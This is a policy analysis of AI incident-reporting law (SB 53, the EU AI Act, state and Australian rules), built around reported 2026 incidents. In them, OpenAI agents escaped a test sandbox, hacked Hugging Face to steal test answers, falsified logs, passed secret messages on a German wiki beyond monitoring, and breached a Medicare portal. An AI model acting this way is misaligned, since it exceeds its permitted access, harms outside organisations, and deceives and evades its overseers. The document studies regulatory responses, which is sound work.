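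OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

The AI research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission and published a report in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

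OpenAI limited this investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when. The answer matters legally because SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident.

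### Whether SB 53 required a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. Arnold and Llerena rule those three out because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. One of the three could still apply, but only on the strained reading that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several required elements. The first is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every available means to complete the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. The falsified logs,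 which became public about a month later, make this element much easier to establish.

The second element requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but one designed to measure their skill at cyberattacks on set tasks in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this element is arguably met, since as far as they know OpenAI neither designed the test to produce an attack on a real company nor expected one. This seems right, because if any test of a related skill qualified for the exemption, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong during its most dangerous tests.

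The last element is that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a limited breach of one company is far less severe than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The case for reporting depends heavily on what "demonstrates" means. If the event itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, the case is weak, because stealing test answers did little to raise that likelihood. The case is much stronger if the event only has to reveal that the risk was higher than the developer had believed. OpenAI had relied on a closed environment to contain models with their filters off, and that environment failed. A developer that learns this should raise its estimate of what could go wrong in its next test. The statute does not specify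 which meaning applies, and no court has had to decide.

Because the elements must all be present, moderate doubts about each one can together make it unlikely that a company has to report. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the agents' conduct counts as deception, an 80% chance that it fell outside the exempt kind of evaluation, and a 30% chance that it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company must report is about 17%. Evidence of falsified logs might raise the first figure to 95%, but the overall chance would rise only to about 23%, so the company would still have a respectable argument for not reporting.

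Arnold and Llerena also argue that a developer often can't tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether the public is at greater risk, until someone has investigated. Incident reports are supposed to produce that information, but SB 53 requires a report only once it is known. They propose requiring a report when an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures could all qualify. This test would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it is vaguer than a list of harms, and they accept that a regulator would need the power to refine it with detailed rules.

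California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because SB 53 requires few details and OpenAI's voluntary announcement of 21 July probably covered most of them. Arnold and Llerena write that outsiders still needed to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how soon it warned the victim. They also point out that companies that disclose voluntarily draw more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

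### California's reply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's account does not identify which element he thought was missing. The hearing took place about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their report, so the state may have reached this view without knowing about the falsified logs.

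In a later statement to Mission Local, the Office said SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true and sensible, since the state doesn't need a report under a catastrophic-risk law when criminals steal an AI company's customer records. But the answer is weak here, because the company's own models carried out the attack and the law was meant to help the government respond to dangerous capabilities.

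Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, and the first annual summary was not due until January 2027. The public therefore could not tell whether the state had received no reports because there was nothing to report or because companies had read the law narrowly.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might plausibly have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand, but there is no way to check. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

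### The Medicare portal

The timeline of the Australian case is the easiest to establish because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | 0 |
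| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies have been informed | About 92 |
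| 23 November | A minister tables the correspondence in parliament | 157 |

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.

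OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody at the company appears to have known about it for the first 54 days, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but an early warning would have let Services Australia begin its own checks sooner.

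The company then sent its warning to an address for the public to report security problems. In the email, it described a "security vulnerability" and said an OpenAI model had used it to read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. It offered to brief the agency's security team and share evidence.

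That inbox is a reasonable place to report a website flaw but a poor place to tell a government that an AI agent has broken into one of its systems. Staff checked it once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours before going through the ordinary process for checking tips. The government was slow too, taking nine days from the email's arrival to inform the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies. The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A named contact for AI incidents on each side could have prevented much of this delay and worry.

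The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's earlier article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On the known facts, SB 53 would not have required a report. The breach injured nobody, there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, and a breach of medical spending statistics is far from a catastrophe. The incident also fits the EU definition badly, because no serious harm is known. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. An AI agent could therefore break into a government's health data portal without clearly triggering a duty to report under any of these AI laws.

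### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents spent two months communicating with one another on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that outside researchers found the activity and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it. It also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything.

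OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning its models had acted in ways the company did not intend. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks.

Two days later Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). He would not say when the company had sent it, according to The Next Web. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A report sent soon after OpenAI's leaders learned of the incident could comply, but one sent only after the researchers had published would be harder to defend.

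Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states, however, that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had also reported the Hugging Face attack, so journalists may have differed over which incident Regnier meant by "an incident report". The evidence that OpenAI did report the wiki incident is somewhat better, since The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, describes his confirmation as specifically about the wiki. The conflict is unresolved because the Commission has not published the report.

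It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to report it. Eighteen thousand unwanted messages are a nuisance to the site's owner, but hardly one of the serious harms the AI Act lists. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the agents posted on a site that anyone can edit, and nothing was stolen. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event.

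The event was still important because thousands of agents had found a way to communicate outside the systems OpenAI was watching. Agents also left one another secret messages during the Hugging Face attack. A law that requires reports only after measurable harm would not cover an early warning like this one.

### RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

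Euractiv presents this as a failure to report an incident as EU rules require, but also acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the rules. By OpenAI's account nothing reportable happened, and even if the agents tried to exploit a flaw, as the researchers claim, the Act's definition does not cover attempts that cause no harm. The regulator could settle the factual dispute only by examining OpenAI's records, and a duty to report near-misses would have given it a reason to ask for them.

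OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, which appears to be the most serious of its known incidents. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the EU reporting duty fairly narrowly. That inference is reasonable, though it would be weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident.

A broader duty that covered harmless losses of control might also have alerted regulators before the more damaging breaches. The RubyGems and wiki incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The duty would have made no difference, however, if the company discovered the earlier incidents only later.

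### Whether EU law covered the Hugging Face attack

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Other lawyers doubt that the Act covered even this attack. They disagree mainly about the Act's exemption for research, because both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents happened during tests.

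The Next Web explains that Article 55's duties begin once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. On that view, the reporting duty did not cover that model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* similarly described the breach as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

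There are two possible answers to this. The first is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was already on the EU market, the reporting duty could apply to that model whatever the other one's status. This argument would fail in any future incident that involved only unreleased models. The second, broader answer is that the exemption protects research, and breaking into another company's servers is no longer research in any useful sense. That fits the law's purpose better, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But a court might hesitate to narrow an exemption that lawmakers wrote in general terms.

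If the Act did apply, someone would still have to show that the attack caused one of the listed harms. The most likely is serious harm to property, for which the Act doesn't set an amount. The Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, because it expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle the question, because a cautious company might report an event it believes is exempt.

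Besides late reporting, the Commission could pursue the companies under the rule that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The lawyers' objection about testing applies here too. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, takes the wider view that existing AI legislation can address rogue systems.

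### What the AI Office asked the companies

Accounts differ on whether the AI Office sent developers general questions or questions about particular incidents. Most likely, it did both at different times.

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August, a few weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions covered how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. She did not name the recipients of these questions. The Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

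By October she had named some of them. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had sought information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then linked the EU's investigation to two hacking incidents that summer: the Hugging Face attack, and one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

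The evidence linking the requests to the incidents is limited. In her speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named no company and described the requests in the same general terms as in August (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Even so, one of the topics was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which was the safeguard that had failed. Euronews also reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

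Later requests were plainly about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

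Months after the attacks, and a year after the duty to report serious incidents began, the regulator still had to ask how many there had been. The incident reports it had received evidently did not give it a full count, either because the companies had failed to report some events or because the law did not require them to.

### Investigations and proposed changes

The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that these could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The timing may complicate any fine, because OpenAI already had a duty to report when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission gained its power to fine only on 2 August. Staffing is another limit, since the AI Office's safety unit has only about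 40 people, according to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of scientific experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state's emergency office has already said that the attack was not reportable, and the investigation does not imply that OpenAI broke SB 53. Bonta may be able to establish what METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

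OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local, although they opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The change is welcome, but it commits the company to little until someone proposes a specific duty that it would have to accept. On 16 September OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment more quickly and disclosed further cases. This is better than waiting for outsiders to publish, but the company can change the framework whenever it likes. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that, at the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

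Australia set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. According to Information Age, the breach has also strengthened the government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes such a law, mandatory incident reporting for AI developers remains only an option, and the government would depend on the company involved choosing to report the next breach.

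## Which deadlines and response duties would carry over

A US platform that receives a request to remove a nude image has 48 hours to judge whether the request is genuine and whether the person shown consented, and to make a final decision to delete the image or leave it up. New York will give frontier developers a day longer to do far less work. From January 2027, they will have 72 hours to send the state a few basic facts about a critical safety incident.

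A developer can also express doubt in an incident notice. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its agents broke into another company's server, it can write that it suspects a breach and is checking, which is true even if the suspicion proves wrong. A platform can't express doubt by removing an image. If it removes images that it is 30% sure are unlawful, it will be wrong seven times in ten, and each time someone who did nothing wrong loses a post. Short deadlines are therefore safer for incident notices than for removals.

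There are exceptions. A notice that names a customer as a suspected bomb-maker could send the police to an innocent person's home. A notice that describes an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers if it leaked. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, authorities can order measures such as a recall within seven days of a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). If a recall followed automatically from the first notice, a mistaken notice could do as much damage as a mistaken removal.

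California's law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is long enough for a first investigation, but it doesn't require them to report the results. It requires only a short statement that a company could write on the first day. A better design would require a bare notice quickly and an explanation later.

### What two-stage deadlines have achieved elsewhere

The EU already uses staged reporting for data breaches and cyberattacks. Under the GDPR, its data protection law, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply the details in phases, and it must give reasons if it is late. The NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller notification within 72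 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the organisation needs to indicate little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The authority should reply within 24 hours where possible.

Some companies have missed even the 72-hour deadline. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a theft of customers' data 22 days late. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had exposed private tweets. Twitter's American parent company had begun treating the bug as an incident by 3 January 2019, but the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, said it learned of the bug only on 7 January. It notified the regulator on 8 January. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January, so the notice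 was late.

These cases show that regulators can enforce a 72-hour limit without first proving how much harm the breach caused. They can't show how often notices arrive on time, since regulators fine only the companies they catch. They also reveal little about whether early notices help anyone. NIS2 is too recent to settle that, because many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law.

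The Medicare breach is better evidence on whether a short notice is useful. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Staff found it on a Friday afternoon. Information Age's timeline shows that they were strengthening the system's security by Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They did not contact OpenAI for further details until 22 September, Bot Mutiny reports, so the short message was enough for the agency to start work. A notice sent in mid-August might have been vaguer about the flaw, but it could still have named the affected website.

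### Wrong reports and distracted responders

One objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was incomplete. About nine days later, the company added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

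Waiting does not reliably prevent such errors, though. At least four weeks after finding the breach, OpenAI told Services Australia in writing that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, the company said the model had retrieved credentials (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The report was late, and its error mattered for security because stolen credentials can let an intruder return after the original flaw has been repaired.

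Errors in reports are a stronger argument for requiring corrections than for extending deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice requires regular updates, but all three state laws let the company decide whether to amend its report. Under those laws, a developer that wrongly reported that no credentials were taken would have no express duty to correct the report.

The other objection is that writing reports distracts the people trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena partly accept this. They think only a small group of very severe incidents needs a rapid response from the police and others, and that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines. Where fast reporting would get in the way, they would ask for a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over.

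Their concern is justified if the first form is long. Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft template for Article 73 as extensive, although the Act lets companies send an incomplete first report. But if the first report is a five-paragraph email, a colleague can write it while the engineer keeps working on the repair. The authority's follow-up questions may be the larger distraction. A law could limit those until the second report is due, unless people are still in danger.

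OpenAI now favours early notice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon was speaking to angry legislators after a public apology, so his statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do next time. Still, the company will now find it harder to argue that early notice is impractical.

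### When the clock starts

A deadline means little if the company controls when it begins. Content laws mostly count from when the platform receives a notice, which is hard to dispute because the sender has a copy. A platform can still gain time by hiding the notice form, as Facebook did in Germany, or by treating the notice as incomplete.

California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, and a company can argue about what it has discovered. If an engineer finds falsified logs on a Monday, the company's lawyers could say that it discovered only an anomaly that day, and that it won't have discovered a critical safety incident until it establishes that the model was deceiving it and that the risk of catastrophe has risen. On that reading, a slower investigation would push back the deadline.

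The EU starts the deadline when a company becomes aware of an incident, which raises the question of who in the company has to be aware. Twitter's case depended on this question. It could also matter for the German wiki where OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, because unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). If only senior managers' or lawyers' knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadline by being slow to tell them.

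Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider has linked its system to the harm, and within 15 days in ordinary cases. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, warns that a provider could use an incident's severity to justify reporting later, because a serious event may leave it less able to respond. The worst incidents would then be reported most slowly. Karathanasis counts the 15 days from the incident, while Latham & Watkins count them from when the provider becomes aware of it. Counting from awareness is the only workable rule for hidden incidents. If the deadline ran from the incident, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due on 4 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI is known to have found the breach.

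Reasonable belief, the standard in Illinois and one of two in New York, is the hardest trigger to postpone, because a court can ask what a sensible person would have concluded from what the company knew. This standard also has a weakness when different teams know different facts. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack came to light, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

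Neither team necessarily had grounds to believe that a reportable incident had happened, but their two observations together were much more worrying than either alone. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 27 June, a notice would have been due on 30 June, 16 days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A law could encourage companies to connect such observations by treating them as knowing everything their staff know.

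A company can also avoid starting the clock by classifying an event as research. OpenAI described the Medicare breach as part of "internal training and evaluation", which is accurate, but Services Australia had not agreed to take part in an experiment. California exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit, and EU lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to models before release. An exemption for research should end when a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. Arnold and Llerena point to a related problem with duties that apply only during a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, a company can file fewer reports by doing a less rigorous assessment or none at all.

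Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, an incident's classification determines how soon it is published. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving outside parties, take longer (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The slowest track therefore covers many of the cases in which someone outside the company needs a warning. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it does not promise to.

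The best trigger for a first notice would be reasonable suspicion. This would produce more notices than a trigger based on belief, so the first notice should be a short form. The fuller report would be due a fixed time later, whether or not the investigation has finished. The company should also have to record when each serious alert arrived, who reviewed it and why they closed it. An official could then check a date and a name, which is much easier than reconstructing months later what the company believed.

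### The Medicare dates under different clocks

We can use the Medicare breach to compare the effect of the trigger with that of the deadline, if we assume that the event was reportable and that OpenAI's email counted as the report. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when its staff first suspected a breach, but it was no later than 12 August, because they had documented it by then. OpenAI has said it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. In the table, we use 10 September, the day of the email, as the end of the investigation.

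| Deadline | Due date, counting from suspicion on 12 August | Delay of the 10 September email | Due date, counting from an investigation finished on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days late | 11 September |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late | 13 September |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 days late | 15 September |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late | 25 September |

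The email missed every deadline by at least two weeks if the clock started at suspicion, but met all of them if it started when the investigation finished. Changing the starting point moves each due date by 29 days, while replacing the longest deadline with the shortest moves it by only 14. A 24-hour deadline that started when the investigation finished would have fallen later than a 15-day deadline that started at suspicion.

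A trigger based on completion might also have started the clock later than 10 September. OpenAI still referred to its "review to date" in its 28 September statement, so a company in its position could have argued that the clock had not started even then.

None of these deadlines would have made Services Australia check its inbox more often. The 72-hour limit fell on Saturday 15 August, so an email sent just before it might have gone unread until Monday. A 24-hour deadline for developers makes sense only if the receiving authority has someone on duty around the clock.

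### Containing a model and deleting a post

Reporting and response need separate deadlines, because a company can send a notice while it is still working out what to do. Under content law, the platform usually just deletes its copy of the item, but an AI developer has several options, from cutting a model's network access to withdrawing the whole service. Gibson reports that OpenAI added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring after the Australian breaches.

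Requiring developers to shut a model down within a fixed number of hours would recreate the problem of over-removal, sometimes in a more dangerous form. Suppose a health service's AI system answers 10,000 patients a night and gives one in every 100,000 a dangerously wrong answer, or one every ten nights. Withdrawing the system would leave 10,000 people a night without advice, and if more than one in 100,000 of them came to similar harm as a result, the shutdown would do more damage than the fault. It might be better to keep the service running and have nurses check the riskiest answers. Stopping an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack harms hardly anyone outside the company, so a law could reasonably require a developer to pause such a test at once and still leave more discretion over a public service.

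Containment must also preserve the evidence. The NetzDG made networks keep deleted posts for ten weeks, and this duty would carry over well. According to Karathanasis, Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Cutting off network access would usually comply with that rule, but retraining the model or deleting its logs might not. No such duty clearly covered the Hugging Face attack in the United States, and in August 2026 state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data.

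The comparison with removal fails for models whose weights the developer has released. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't switch off their copies or restore a safeguard they have removed. It can withdraw its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, much as a victim of image abuse asks one site after another to delete a picture. But a person can run the model privately without posting it where a platform could find it. Most of the chance to contain the model comes before release, so the most useful duties afterward are to warn users, publish a corrected version and tell the authority what the faulty one can do.

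### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

The US and UK laws on intimate images require platforms to look for copies of a reported picture. The equivalent duty for a developer would be to check whether the same model, or others trained in a similar way, has misbehaved elsewhere. This duty may be the most valuable because it can uncover incidents that no reporting deadline yet covers. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. In the same review, it found activity on three other Australian government websites.

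The search is much harder than looking for a picture, which a platform can find in moments by comparing its digital fingerprint with millions of others. A fault in a model has no such fingerprint. One agent may guess a password and another may use an exposed key, and the logs of the two events will look nothing alike. Someone also has to decide whether each action was improper. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and the company said it was unclear how much of that information was supposed to be accessible. By contrast, the material the agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

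OpenAI has said that it is spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, on its review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated processors (Information Age). A company of OpenAI's size can afford this, but a small developer with a model above the computing threshold might not be able to. The duty should therefore be one of reasonable effort, as it is for copies under the US law, and should start with the systems that resemble the one that failed. A law could also require developers to keep searchable logs, which would make later reviews cheaper.

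### Warning those affected and resuming service

Under content laws, a platform informs the complainant and the person who posted the item, who both already know that it exists. But the owner of a system that an AI agent has entered may be unaware of the incident. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the Australian inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

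A warning to the victim should not wait for the report to the authority, because only the victim can repair its own system or change a stolen password. None of the three state laws contains a general duty to warn the organisations affected. Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell the regulator about most breaches and must separately tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. An AI law could copy this, with an exception when a warning would alert a thief or reveal a flaw that other organisations have not yet fixed.

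The DMCA's rule for restoring material after a counter-notice carries over least well. A fixed wait of about two weeks works tolerably for a picture, because the picture doesn't change and each side has had a chance to act. A model that caused an incident may be just as dangerous two weeks later, and often no opposing party has a right to object. The developer decides whether the model is safe to turn back on, and it loses money every day the model is off.

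Arnold and Llerena note that the public still did not know how or when OpenAI intended to restart its tests, or with what safeguards. In October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. That condition would be severe in a general law, since it could leave a harmless service switched off for years while legislators argued. A more modest rule would require a developer, before restarting a system that escaped its controls, to state the cause, the repair and how it tested the repair. If the cause is still unknown, the developer should have to say so and explain which new limits make a restart acceptable. The authority could then object within a few days, and a service that people urgently need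 could resume under those limits in the meantime.

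## Would AI developers report too much or too little?

A platform that risks a large penalty for keeping a post and almost none for deleting it will delete too readily. AI developers might likewise send the authority everything that could conceivably qualify as an incident, as banks and online platforms do when the law makes them report their customers. But an AI incident report usually describes the developer's own failure, and admitting a failure can hurt a company much more than deleting a stranger's post.

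### When a report is worth its cost

Imagine that a developer's lawyers are looking at an event that may or may not be a critical safety incident. Let q be the chance that the law requires a report, d the chance that the authorities would discover the company's silence, and F the penalty. Silence then has an expected cost of qdF. Let C be the cost of reporting in staff time, reputation and legal exposure. A company that considers only money reports when

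qdF > C.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million. Nobody has measured q or d, but as an illustration, if q is 0.3 and d is 0.1, not reporting costs a developer $30,000 on average. Reporting would cost just as much if it took fifty hours of legal work at $600 an hour, before counting any harm to the company's reputation.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
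| The duty is clearer, so q rises to 0.9 | $90,000 |
| Inspections raise d to 0.5 | $150,000 |
| F is $3 million, New York's maximum for later violations | $90,000 |
| F is $10 million | $300,000 |
| F is zero, as for smaller developers in California | $0 |

The $10 million figure was the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The EU's maximum is far higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be 3% of that, or €600 million, and the same q and d would put the expected cost of not reporting at €18 million.

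These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the authorities always impose the maximum penalty. They also leave out the damage to a company if outsiders caught it hiding an incident. If the company would then lose $5 million in business, whether or not the law required a report, a 10% chance of discovery would add $500,000 to the expected cost of silence. This risk may explain some of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures in 2026 better than SB 53 does.

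Both the fine and the embarrassment depend on d. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. These sources are least likely to reveal incidents that stay inside the developer's own systems.

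Whether companies send too many reports or too few depends largely on C, the cost of a report. With d at 0.1 and F at $1 million, a report that costs $1,000 is worth sending if there is more than a 1% chance that the law requires it. If the report costs $50,000, that chance must exceed 50%. Above $100,000, the company would save money by not reporting, even if it were certain that the law required it to.

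### The CyberTipline

US law requires online companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and passes the reports to the police.

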